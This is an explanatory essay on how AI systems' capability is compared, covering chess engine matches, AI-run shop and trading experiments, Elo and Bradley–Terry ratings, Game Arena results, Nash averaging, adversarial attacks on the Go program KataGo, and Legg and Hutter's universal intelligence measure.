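# Comparing AI systems by how well they achieve goals in the real world

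## What it means to call one system more capable than another

In artificial intelligence research, a system's capability is how well it achieves a given goal when it tries, using specified resources. For decades the clearest comparisons of capability came from games such as chess, checkers and Go, in which two programs play each other and the rules determine who won. AI companies now also sell agents, which are systems that pursue a goal on their own, and people use them to run shops, write software and negotiate prices. Buyers, developers and governments want to know which agent is more capable, and they often say that one model "beats" another. That word has an exact meaning in games, but it takes some work to define outside them.

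### What a chess result claims

The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a competition for chess programs, finished its 29th season in April 2026 with a 100-game match between Stockfish and Reckless. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* gives the score as 59–41, with 41 wins, 36 draws and 23 losses for Stockfish. Calling Stockfish the stronger engine means that it will score more points than Reckless over many games in which both programs start from the same positions, have the same amount of time, and play to win.

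The organisers work hard to meet each of those conditions. Strong engines mostly draw from the ordinary starting position and tend to repeat themselves. In one 100-game test that TCEC ran, 88% of the games fell into just five categories of opening. So the final uses 50 prepared openings, many of which favour one colour, and each engine plays every opening from both sides. Chessdom's *Stockfish with a solid lead at the TCEC Superfinal halfway mark* includes a game table in which White won both games in ten of the first 25 openings. Anyone who saw only one game from each of those pairs would have learned little beyond which engine had White. In nine other openings, one engine outscored the other over the two games, and Stockfish was ahead in eight. Nine tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 4% of the time.

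Short matches are much weaker evidence of which engine is stronger. Earlier in the season the same two engines had met over eight games, and Chessdom reports a score of only 4.5–3.5. A third engine, Leela Chess Zero, apparently scored 50% against Stockfish at that stage. In the forum thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026), Uri Blass dismissed that result because it came from too few games, and pointed to Leela's record in six earlier 100-game finals, where it scored between 41.5 and 48. TCEC gives the example of a match with 95 draws, three wins for one side and two for the other. Luck could easily decide such a match, since five decisive games must produce a winner even if the engines are equally strong.

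The organisers are even stricter about equal conditions. TCEC removes the engines' own opening books, forbids calculating on the opponent's time, and has switched off a memory setting that might have sped up one program and not the other. Chessdom's *When Code Meets Class* recounts that the organisers restarted the 2026 final from game one after a compiler version left Reckless running at about half speed, although the Reckless team accepted that people expected Stockfish to win under any conditions.

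Two chess engines in a match have exactly opposed goals, since every point for one is a point the other fails to get. The result is clear, but what it measures can be less clear. *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) reports that in the previous final Leela lost a drawn position on time, probably because of a bug in its time management. The loss counted in the match, but TCEC's rating list, under rules from around its 14th season, leaves out games lost on time. So even here, "stronger" can mean the program that wins more or the program that plays better chess, and these may not be the same program.

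### The same claim about a shop

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that evaluates AI safety, put an agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first month or so, when the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop. The agent's instructions, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, were to generate profits, with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. The shop lost money in this first phase. In the second, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), newer models took over (Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5) and weeks of loss became rare.

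The newer model is probably a more capable shopkeeper, but the profits alone cannot establish this, because Anthropic changed more than the model. It also changed the agent's instructions, added software for tracking customers, provided a web browser for comparing suppliers, and made the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them. It brought in two helper agents, one as chief executive and one to design merchandise, and opened machines in New York and London. Anthropic counts the checking procedures among the most effective changes and suspects that the chief executive did more harm than good. Because Anthropic made these changes together, nobody can say how much of the profit is due to the model. A fair comparison would have both models run the shop under the same conditions.

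Evaluators also have to choose when to measure results. Andon Labs later opened a real store in San Francisco, and KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the owners gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. An agent that spends heavily on stock in its first months might have made less profit than a cautious one by the third month but more by the third year.

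The goals are not properly opposed either. A customer who buys a drink at a fair price gains along with the shop, and two shops can both make money. Profit measures the result as a number, but that number depends on whether anyone charges the shop for the work people did in delivering the goods, stacking the shelves and getting the office agents out of bad deals. Repeating the test is hardest of all. Anthropic let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try both set-ups, but it cannot rerun the first phase with colleagues who have never met the agent.

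### Words that are easy to confuse

An *agent* is a system that takes actions in response to what it observes, in pursuit of a goal. Its *environment* is everything it acts on and observes, including other agents. The boundary between them depends on the question being studied. The chief executive agent is part of the environment in a study of the shopkeeper, but part of the agent in a study of the whole operation. It is easy to credit an agent with results that come from a change in its environment. For example, unwise discounts fell in the second phase partly because of better prompts and partly because customers, by Anthropic's account, had begun to tire of asking.

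A *goal* is the outcome an agent is meant to bring about, and a score means little until someone has specified the goal. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which Claude agents traded employees' belongings on their behalf, one participant wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice and "not a haggler". An agent that sold his things cheaply might have served him perfectly, but anyone judging it by the money it made would have considered it a weak bargainer.

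*Capability* is always relative to a goal, and a system that can do every task a goal involves may still fail to achieve it. In Retail Owner's *When an AI agent opens a new store*, one of the makers of the agent, Luna, said it could do each of a shopkeeper's tasks individually but might lack some strategic element. The store had taken in $2,000 at the time.

*Propensity* is what a system tends to do or try, as opposed to what it can do. Anthropic suspects that many of the office shop's bad bargains came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to treat customers the way a friend who wants to be nice would. If so, anyone who concludes from the giveaways that the model cannot set a price has mistaken a propensity for an inability. Other failures look more like ignorance. The agents were ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price, which a 1958 US law forbids,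 and they dropped the plan as soon as a staff member told them about the law.

*Resources* are what a system has to work with besides skill: money, computing power, time, information, access and allies. Luna placed large unnecessary orders and stayed open, which reflects its $100,000 more than its skill. It also had human attendants to greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). People have long worried about confusing skill with resources. When *Measuring Optimization Power* proposed scoring an agent by how improbable its results would be without it, a reader answered that wealth and power also let people achieve improbable things.

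The *harness* is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Anthropic thinks Sonnet 3.7, the first model it had run a shop, probably struggled because it lacked such tools. If a comparison listed only model names, readers would blame that failure on the model.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

A weak chess player cannot tell what Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, will play next, and would guess the same move for him as for any lesser grandmaster. The Read the Sequences essay *Belief in Intelligence* argues that believing Kasparov is the better player means making a prediction about how the game will end. The better the weak player thinks Kasparov is, the more probability he puts on the whole class of final positions that are wins for Kasparov.

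The essay gives the everyday example of a friend driving someone to the airport in a city the passenger doesn't know. The passenger can't predict any of the turns but is still confident of arriving. To be confident, he has to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight and plans well enough to get him there. He must also believe that the friend knows the city, which depends on the city as well as the driver.

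A commenter in *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence* objected that coins behave the same way. Nobody can predict the result of a single toss, yet about half of a large number of tosses will come up heads, and coins are not trying to do anything. I find a reply in the literature's best example, a thought experiment about Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in the 1990s.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* compares Deep Blue with an imagined player called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, an opponent writes down honest probabilities for what it will play. RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to those same probabilities. The opponent's move-by-move forecasts are identical for the two players, yet the opponent expects a far harder game against Deep Blue. When Deep Blue makes a surprising move, it has probably found something the opponent missed, while a surprising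 move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The chances for each toss of a coin contain everything there is to know about the total number of heads, but to predict the outcome of a game against Deep Blue, the observer also needs to know that it selects moves because they lead to a win.

The argument doesn't hold in a game as small as noughts and crosses, where the best play is common knowledge and a perfect player's moves are about as predictable as its results. In richer settings, predicting the result can require knowledge the observer lacks. Someone who forecast a profit for the first office shop would have been wrong, and could not have told from the loss alone whether the model was pursuing something other than profit, planning badly, or working without facts about its suppliers and customers.

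### Contests and parallel trials

In a contest, two systems act against each other in one environment, as when two chess engines play a match. In a parallel trial, they attempt the same task separately and their results are compared, as when two engines solve the same set of chess puzzles. A contest shows which system is better but not how good either one is, because two weak players produce a winner as readily as two strong ones. A parallel trial gives each system its own score, but it doesn't show which is better if both solve every puzzle.

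Project Deal had elements of both a parallel trial and direct competition. Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each and ran four separate copies of a market in which AI agents made deals for them without human approval. In two of the copies, each participant's agent ran on either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5, chosen at random. When the same item sold through Opus in one copy and Haiku in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. This comparison is close to a parallel trial, though other traders' models also changed between the copies. The agents also traded directly with each other, and across the 161 items that sold at least twice, Anthropic estimates that Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12.

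Because models were randomly assigned, the people, their goods and their instructions stayed the same while the model changed, which was not true of the office shop. The market still differs from a chess match because both sides of a trade can gain. Opus users closed about two more deals each, but Haiku users did not notice that they had done worse. Of 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the trades Opus had made and 11 preferred Haiku's.

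Claims that compare AI agents with people often imply a trial in which both do the same task under the same conditions. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told Fortune (2026) that he does not think humans could now do much better than an AI agent at running the vending machine. To test that, a person would have to run the same machine with the same budget, suppliers and customers.

### Full and partial rankings

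A full ranking places every system above, below or level with every other. A more cautious partial ranking places system A above system B only if A does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. Some pairs then have no order. The success rates in this table are invented.

| System | Chess games won | Software bugs fixed | Shop months in profit | Bargains closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
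| X | 90% | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Y | 50% | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| Z | 45% | 55% | 50% | 35% |

X outranks Z because it ties on the shop and leads on every other task. Y also outranks Z. Neither X nor Y outranks the other, because X is better at chess and Y is better at the other three tasks. Averaging the scores would put X ahead of Y by 60 to 57.5, but if chess counted half as much as each other task, Y would lead by 58.6 to 55.7 with no change in either system. Adding a fifth task could stop X from outranking Z, but it could never make X or Y outrank the other.

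*Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes two newcomers to a town, Alice, who memorises the routes she needs, and Beth, who studies the map. Alice may be faster on her own routes, but Beth will drive better everywhere else. Most people would call Beth the more capable driver, giving more weight to the unfamiliar journeys.

The ranking of chess engines also depends on how openings are weighted. Reckless outscored Stockfish in one of those first 25 openings, a line of the Sicilian Defence, so on these results Stockfish was not better in every opening, though two games are thin evidence. Stockfish is champion because TCEC adds up the points and counts every opening equally. According to TCEC, a single specialist, Jeroen Noomen, selects the openings for the final. Chess players accept that arrangement, but there is no agreed list of tasks for agents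 that work in shops, offices and markets. If Anyone Builds It concedes that nobody yet has a formal way to quantify the range of challenges and environments that a general comparison would have to cover.

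## How ratings from contests work, and where they fail

Total points decide a match between two engines, but they cannot rank engines that have never played each other or that faced opponents of different strength. Chess federations deal with this by giving every player a rating. Most of these ratings are based on Arpad Elo's system, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score when they play each other.

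### From a rating gap to a forecast

Count a win as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the higher-rated player's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. The higher-rated player's expected score is 0.76 with a gap of 200 points, 0.91 with a gap of 400 and 0.99 with a gap of 800. The size of a point is set by convention so that every 400 points multiply the odds by ten. An expected score differs from a chance of winning because a draw counts as half a win. A player with an expected score of 0.76 might win 76 games in 100 and lose the rest, or win 52 and draw 48.

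The formula can also convert a score into a rating gap. Stockfish's 59–41 win over Reckless corresponds to a gap of about 63 points, but that figure holds only for TCEC's lopsided openings. Games from the ordinary starting position would probably produce more draws and a smaller gap, even if neither program changed.

After each game, a player's rating changes by K times the difference between the actual and the expected score, where K is a constant that sets how fast ratings change. If K is 20 and a player rated 1600 plays one rated 2000, the lower-rated player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10), or about 0.09. If he wins, he gains 20 × (1 − 0.09), or about 18 points, and his opponent loses 18. If he loses, his rating falls by about 1.8 points and his opponent's rises by the same amount. If he beats players rated 2000 once in every eleven games, he gains 18 points once and loses 1.8 points ten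 times, so his rating stays the same. If he wins more often than that, his rating rises until his expected score matches his results.

### Fitting every rating at once

Updating ratings after each game makes recent games count for more, which suits human players because their skill changes over time. The skill of an AI model with fixed weights doesn't change, so the order of its games carries no information about it. Evaluators of such models usually prefer the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each player i a strength γᵢ and sets the chance that i beats j at γᵢ/(γᵢ + γⱼ). Evaluators then choose the strengths that make the full set of recorded results most probable. Defining a player's rating as 400 × log₁₀ γ turns the win probability into Elo's formula.

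Suppose A scores 15 out of 20 against B, B scores 15 out of 20 against C, and A never plays C. Strengths of 9, 3 and 1 fit both results, since 9/(9+3) and 3/(3+1) are both 0.75. The model then predicts that A will score 9/(9+1), or 0.9, against C. Ratings are convenient because they can predict results between systems that haven't played each other, but this assumes that strength carries over from one pairing to the next.

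Draws usually count as half a win and half a loss, so a hundred draws between two players produce the same ratings as fifty wins each. Ratings lose more information when many players compete. Balduzzi and colleagues (2018) proved in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that ratings of this kind settle where each player's total predicted score equals its total actual score. If every pair plays equally often, the ratings depend only on these totals, so very different patterns of who beat whom can produce identical ratings.

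### A rating belongs to its pool

The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating would leave every forecast unchanged. The zero point is arbitrary and does not represent any particular level of skill. If two groups of players have never played each other, the best player in each can be rated 2000, and nobody can tell from those ratings which of the two is better.

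Chess engines earn their ratings almost entirely against other engines, while grandmasters earn theirs against people. Stockfish had passed 3700 by August 2025, according to Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*. The highest rating any human has reached under FIDE, the international chess federation, is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, from 2014. Under the rating formula, that gap of 818 points means Carlsen at his best would expect less than one point from a hundred games against Stockfish. Nobody seriously doubts that Stockfish would win such a match, but the 818 points come from subtracting ratings in two separate pools, and no series of games has measured the difference. Odds games, in which the engine starts with a piece missing, offer a more direct way to compare engines with people.

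Another way to avoid depending on the pool of players is to grade moves as well as results. Ismail (2022), in *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge*, used chess engines to grade more than a billion moves, and combined the mistakes they found with the game results into a score on which the average human gets 100. Carlsen averaged 161 in world championship games, and the best version of Stockfish got 178 in games against other engines. The strongest engines' measured mistakes were below zero, which Ismail takes to mean that they were better than the engine grading them. The method therefore becomes unreliable for the strongest engines, where a common scale would be most useful.

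### General-purpose models at chess, poker and Werewolf

In August 2025 Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, launched Game Arena, where general-purpose language models play games against each other. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* acknowledged at the launch that specialised engines such as Stockfish would beat all of them. Game Arena's opening event was a knockout, which OpenAI's o3 won without losing a game, but its leaderboards are based on every model playing every other.

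*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest results, from tests of eleven models that were current in February 2026. In chess, each pair of models played 40 games, with each model playing White in 20. A model received the position and the moves so far as text, with no list of legal moves, and lost the game after four illegal or unreadable attempts at a move. The instructions were to play the strongest move, because a model might otherwise treat the task as a friendly game.

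The organisers set the lowest fitted rating, DeepSeek V3.2's, at zero, and the highest was Gemini 3 Pro's at 1325. Under the rating formula, DeepSeek would score about half a point in a thousand games against Gemini. Forty games are too few to measure a score that lopsided, so the size of the gap depends on results involving the models rated between them.

The ratings at the bottom of the table also mix two kinds of failure, failing to finish games and playing them badly. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five retries to finish a game, and often more than ten. *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* proposes estimating separately how often a model breaks off a game through timeouts or invalid moves and how well it does in the games it completes. It tests this approach on about 38,000 matches across 30 games.

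Gemini 3 Pro has a quite different rating in chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*: 1963 at its high reasoning setting. Its opponents there include engines of known strength, which chessbenchllm uses to tie its ratings to those of Lichess, a popular chess site. The list also includes newer models that have played very few games. GPT-6 Astra, at a medium setting, is rated 1864 after 14 games, and Claude Opus 5.5 has a range of 1410 to 2156 after four. The three models' ranges overlap, so nobody can yet say which plays the best chess at these settings.

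The poker games in Game Arena were heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game with no cap on bets. Luck affects results far more in poker than in chess. To reduce its effect, each pair of models played 10,000 deals twice, swapping seats and cards the second time so that both got the same hands. Ten models played 900,000 hands in all. A model's score is the number of big blinds it wins per 100 hands. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets.

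Werewolf is a conversation game for eight players. Two secret werewolves eliminate a player each night, and each day everyone argues and votes on whom to expel. One villager can investigate a player each night and another can protect one. The village side won 73% of trial games, so the organisers changed the usual rules and brought that down to 57%. Eight models then played 31,472 games. A model's win rate depends heavily on the roles it draws, so the rating compares win rates within the same role. It is expressed as the number of percentage points by which a model leads or trails a weighted mix of rivals.

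These are the scores of the eight models that played all three games, with their places among the eight.

| Model | Chess rating | Poker, big blinds per 100 hands | Werewolf rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 (1st) | −15.2 (6th) | +0.10 (1st) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 (2nd) | +5.5 (5th) | −0.36 (2nd) |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 (3rd) | +46.6 (1st) | −1.12 (3rd) |
| Grok 4 | 773 (4th) | +27.1 (2nd) | −5.28 (7th) |
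| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 (5th) | −19.2 (7th) | −5.23 (6th) |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 (6th) | −94.9 (8th) | −6.78 (8th) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 (7th) | +17.6 (3rd) | −1.31 (4th) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 (8th) | +12.8 (4th) | −3.67 (5th) |

The best chess player in the table lost money at poker, and the two worst chess players made money. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. It is 0.62 between chess and Werewolf, 0.21 between poker and Werewolf, and 0.02 between chess and poker. Eight models are too few for precise correlations, but using these chess ratings to pick a poker player would have worked no better than picking at random.

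Gemini 3 Pro struggled partly because it played too cautiously for a two-player game. It voluntarily put money into only 55% of hands, the fewest of any model, and folded its big blind to 44% of opening raises, the most of any model. We can't tell from the scores whether it could have played more boldly if told to, which is a question about propensity. GPT-5.2's first place looks more reliable, because the model also came first in Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, a separate contest with 17 models at ten-seat tables.

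Even within poker, the ranking depends on whether one counts total winnings or head-to-head records. Grok 4 came third of ten models in winnings but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. It owed its place to large wins over weak players, especially GPT-5 mini, which it beat in 90% of their matches. GPT-5 mini finished last by a wide margin but beat Gemini 3 Pro in 65% of their matches.

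Game Arena has since grown, and *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a single rating fitted across ten games. The organisers weight each result by 1/N, where N is the number of results recorded for that game, so a quick game with many results counts no more than a slow one. When new models join, the organisers hold the average rating of a set of unchanged older models fixed, so the newcomers do not shift the scale's zero point. They also stop scheduling matches between two models once it is fairly certain which ranks higher, and this cut the number of matches by 61.7%.

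Even with equal weights, the rating depends heavily on which ten games are included. Five of the ten are board games in which both players see everything, so half of the rating measures the kind of skill that Gemini 3 Pro excelled at in the earlier chess results. The imbalance is easier to see in scores collected by Plomecka and colleagues, who had fifteen AI researchers rate each game for six kinds of skill, such as planning and inferring what others are thinking.

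### Cycles

A single number per player cannot describe a group in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. For example, three rock-paper-scissors programs could each play a different move almost every time, so that each wins 99% of its games against one rival and 1% against the other.

| Row's score against column | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Average | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | – | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0 |
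| Paper | 0.99 | – | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Scissors | 0.01 | 0.99 | – | 0.50 | 0 |

All three have the same average, so they get the same rating, and Elo forecasts 0.5 for every pairing. Each forecast is about as wrong as a forecast of 0.5 can be. More games would not fix this, because the ratings already fit the totals perfectly.

Balduzzi and colleagues re-examined published results for eight real Go programs and found a cycle among three of them. A version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that relied on its value network (which estimates who is winning) beat a version that relied on its policy network (which suggests moves) in 70% of games. The policy version beat an older program called Zen every time, and Zen beat the value version in 60% of games. Elo ratings fitted to all eight programs gave the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings. Balduzzi and colleagues then gave each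 program extra numbers to describe its style as well as its overall strength. The new forecasts gave the right favourite in all three pairings, but the new ratings no longer rank the programs in a single order.

Apparent cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, can also arise by chance in small samples. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found no cycles in the full set of 31,472 Werewolf games, but random samples of 1,000 games from the same data contained about two cycles each on average. Luck is therefore the first explanation to suspect when a cycle appears over a few dozen games.

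### Nash averaging

A second weakness of contest ratings is that anyone can shift them by entering copies of a program. If someone enters a second, identical Scissors program in the contest above, Rock has two opponents it beats and one it loses to, and Paper has the reverse. If every pair plays equally often, the fitted ratings now put Rock about 90 points above the two Scissors programs and about 180 above Paper, although no program has become better or worse at the game. These ratings imply that Rock has a 74% chance of beating Paper, but Paper wins 99 times in 100.

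This matters in practice for language models because companies release families of similar models and users send thousands of similar requests. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* that Elo-based leaderboards built on users' requests can be distorted in the same way, whether or not anyone intends it.

Balduzzi and colleagues propose a remedy called Nash averaging, which starts from the table of win rates. It first replaces each win rate p with its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so 50% becomes 0, 99% becomes about 4.6 and 1% becomes about −4.6.

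In the second step, two imaginary managers each pick a program to send into a match, and each manager's payoff is the log-odds that the chosen program wins. A manager may pick at random, with fixed probabilities for each program. If one program is the favourite against all the others, both managers should always send it. If the programs are one each of Rock, Paper and Scissors, a manager whose choice is predictable can be beaten, so the only safe plan is to send each program a third of the time. Game theorists call such a pair of plans a Nash equilibrium because neither manager can gain by changing plan alone.

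Each program's score is then its average log-odds against this safe mix. Rock scores 4.6 × 1/3 − 4.6 × 1/3 = 0. Paper and Scissors also score 0, so all three tie, as they do under Elo.

When the second Scissors program arrives, the managers still want to send Scissors a third of the time in total. They can divide that third between the two identical programs in any way and be equally safe, so the method always takes the most even mix, which gives each copy a sixth. Rock's score is now 4.6 × (1/6 + 1/6) − 4.6 × 1/3, which is still 0. Twenty copies of Scissors would share the same third and leave the scores unchanged.

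The same method works for tasks. One manager picks programs, the other picks tasks on which programs do badly, and two copies of a task share the weight that one would have had. An evaluator could therefore include every available test without worrying that a dozen of them measure the same thing. Treating tasks as opponents also lets evaluators give tasks Elo ratings.

With Nash averaging, a small change in the results can switch the safe mix from one set of programs to another, as Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge. When one program beats all the others, the method scores the rest only on how they fare against that one, so the scores are of little use for comparing two middling programs.

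Extending the method beyond two managers with opposed interests is also hard, because there may be several equilibria and no basis for choosing among them. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* gives the example of traffic, where driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria. Liu and colleagues nevertheless developed a version with three managers, two of whom pick models while the third picks the test. The Werewolf ratings in Game Arena use this approach and treat the game's roles as the tests.

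In 2018 Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to Atari video games, then a standard test for learning programs, using published scores for 20 players, one of them human, on 54 games. A plain average over the games put several programs ahead of the human. Under Nash averaging the human tied for first place, and they concluded that programs had perhaps not yet surpassed people at Atari. In 2020, however, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 games of the standard set. The 2018 tie was also weaker evidence than it sounds, because every player in the safe mix gets the same top score. A human who was far better than the programs at a few games could therefore reach first place while losing most of the others.

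### How weak opponents beat KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. The attacker trained against a frozen copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict its replies.

The first attack tricked KataGo into passing, which ended the game before it had secured its territory under the scoring rules that Go programs use. Human amateurs beat the attacker easily. Go players objected that the attacker had won on a technicality, because people at a board would have scored those games for KataGo. The researchers then found an attack that avoids this objection. KataGo surrounds one of the attacker's groups with a ring of stones, and the attacker then surrounds the ring and captures it before KataGo reacts. This attack won more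 than 97% of games against KataGo at settings well above human strength. Human experts learned it and used it to beat top programs without a computer's help.

A high rating is evidence of how a system will do against opponents like those in its rating pool. KataGo's rating is still a good guide in this sense, since almost any stranger who plays it will lose. But to dominate, a system must beat anyone who might play it, including someone who has studied it in order to defeat it, and ordinary opponents in a rating pool don't do that. Even if one did, the rating would show little sign of it. If KataGo played a hundred opponents equally often and one was the attacker, it would lose about 1% of the available points to that opponent.

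Nash averaging would overcorrect. KataGo beats the amateur, the amateur beats the first attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo, at least when KataGo plays without looking ahead. Because these three players form a cycle, the method would give the amateur and KataGo equal ratings. That is fair if the question is whether any opponent can beat a player, but it would be a very poor guide for someone betting on the next game between KataGo and the amateur.

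The first attackers needed a fixed copy of the program to practise on and a great many games, which counts in KataGo's favour. Many agents that companies now sell would give a determined rival similar opportunities, since the same model serves every customer and a competing shop can test an agent's prices all day. The human players needed even less, because they could study the attacker's games and copy the method.

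A high rating might come closer to meaning dominance if developers could train the weakness away. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences: training KataGo on hand-built positions that contain the ring, training it against a succession of new attackers, and replacing its network with one of a different design. Some of the defended programs withstood the known attacks, but each lost to new attackers trained against it. Most of the attacks that worked reliably were new versions of the ring.

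## Definitions that cover every environment

A contest rating depends on who is in the pool and which game they play, so KataGo's rating doesn't predict how well it would run a shop. Some researchers have tried to define capability without picking opponents or tasks. The best-known definition averages an agent's results over every environment a computer could simulate. Another measures how few of the possible outcomes in a single environment are at least as good as the one the agent achieved.

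### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) turns the informal idea that intelligence is an ability to achieve goals in many different environments into an equation. The agent and its environment take turns: the agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as it can, but an evaluator can set it almost any task by deciding what earns reward, much as a trainer uses treats to teach a dog a trick.

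The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(m)) × V(π, m), summed over all computable environments m

The agent π is a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. An environment m is computable if a program can describe how it behaves, including the probabilities of any chance events. V(π, m) is the expected total reward that π collects in m. K(m), the Kolmogorov complexity of m, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes m. Each environment has weight 2^(−K(m)), which halves with every extra bit in that program.

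There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8 expects 10 to come next. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but the fifth number it gives is 58. With this weighting, agents that expect 10 do better on average than agents that expect 58.

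Any such measure also has to weigh early rewards against late ones, because the ranking can change with the cut-off date, as it could for the San Francisco store. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a cut-off by including only environments whose total reward over all time never exceeds 1. Some of these environments give most of their reward early and others late, so how much patience raises a system's score depends on the weight each kind gets.

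### How the weights decide the ranking

Suppose that only three environments counted, and that two agents earned these invented rewards.

| Environment | A's reward | B's reward | Weight on machine 1 | Weight on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Maze | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Card game | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The "machine" is the reference machine, an idealised computer that runs all the programs. The choice of machine matters because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. On machine 1, the shortest programs for the three environments are one, two and three bits long. A scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.525, and B scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.9 = 0.5875, so B is more intelligent.

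On machine 2 the maze takes one more bit to describe, perhaps because its language has no command for building walls. That halves the maze's weight, so A now leads 0.5 to 0.475, although neither agent has changed.

Changing the machine can lengthen an environment's shortest program by at most the length of a translator that lets the new machine run the old one's programs. But the weights fall exponentially with program length, so a translator of 100 bits, or about a dozen characters of text, could shrink a weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

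A could also overtake B on machine 1 if the untested environments were counted. The weights of all environments add up to at most 1, and these three add up to 0.875, so the rest could have a combined weight of up to 0.125. That is twice B's lead of 0.0625.

### Simple learners above Deep Blue

Legg and Hutter estimate how several kinds of agent would rank. Deep Blue excels at chess, but chess is only one environment, with a fairly long description, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. It therefore ranks below a very basic learner that keeps a table of the average reward after each action and usually repeats the action with the highest average.

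Remembering more of the past improves that learner, and so does planning ahead. In one environment, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward or climb for none. A learner that looks only one turn ahead will usually rest, although climbing would let it slide down on the next turn for eight times the reward.

AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter that no computer can run, gets the top score. It considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter do not know how humans would rank, but suggest that humans might not score much higher than some learning algorithms.

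This ranking is of little use to someone who wants an AI to run a shop. A program that described an office shop with its customers and suppliers would be very long, so success there would add practically nothing to an agent's score. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes a similar point about cars. Nobody would want AIXI to drive them, because it starts without any knowledge of roads, and agents that start with knowledge of Earth can outperform it on Earth. Google's self-driving car would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

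Legg and Hutter deliberately base each environment's weight on its complexity and ignore how hard it is to do well there. A simple environment is not necessarily easy, and one with an extremely complicated description might give the full reward whatever the agent does.

### Choosing a machine to suit the agent

Legg and Hutter knew that changing the reference machine could reorder agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that if any machine is allowed, the change can shift an agent's score by almost the full range of the scale.

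One of Leike and Hutter's constructions is a trap for AIXI. If an agent's first action is the one AIXI would take on the original machine, the agent gets a reward of 0 forever. Any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. They then choose a new machine on which the trap has, say, 99.9% of the total weight. On this machine AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

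They can also set the weights to favour almost any agent, provided a computer could run it. They give most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent being tested acts exactly as the favoured agent would, and that gives no reward after the first departure. With a suitable machine, an agent that does nothing can score as close to the maximum as they like.

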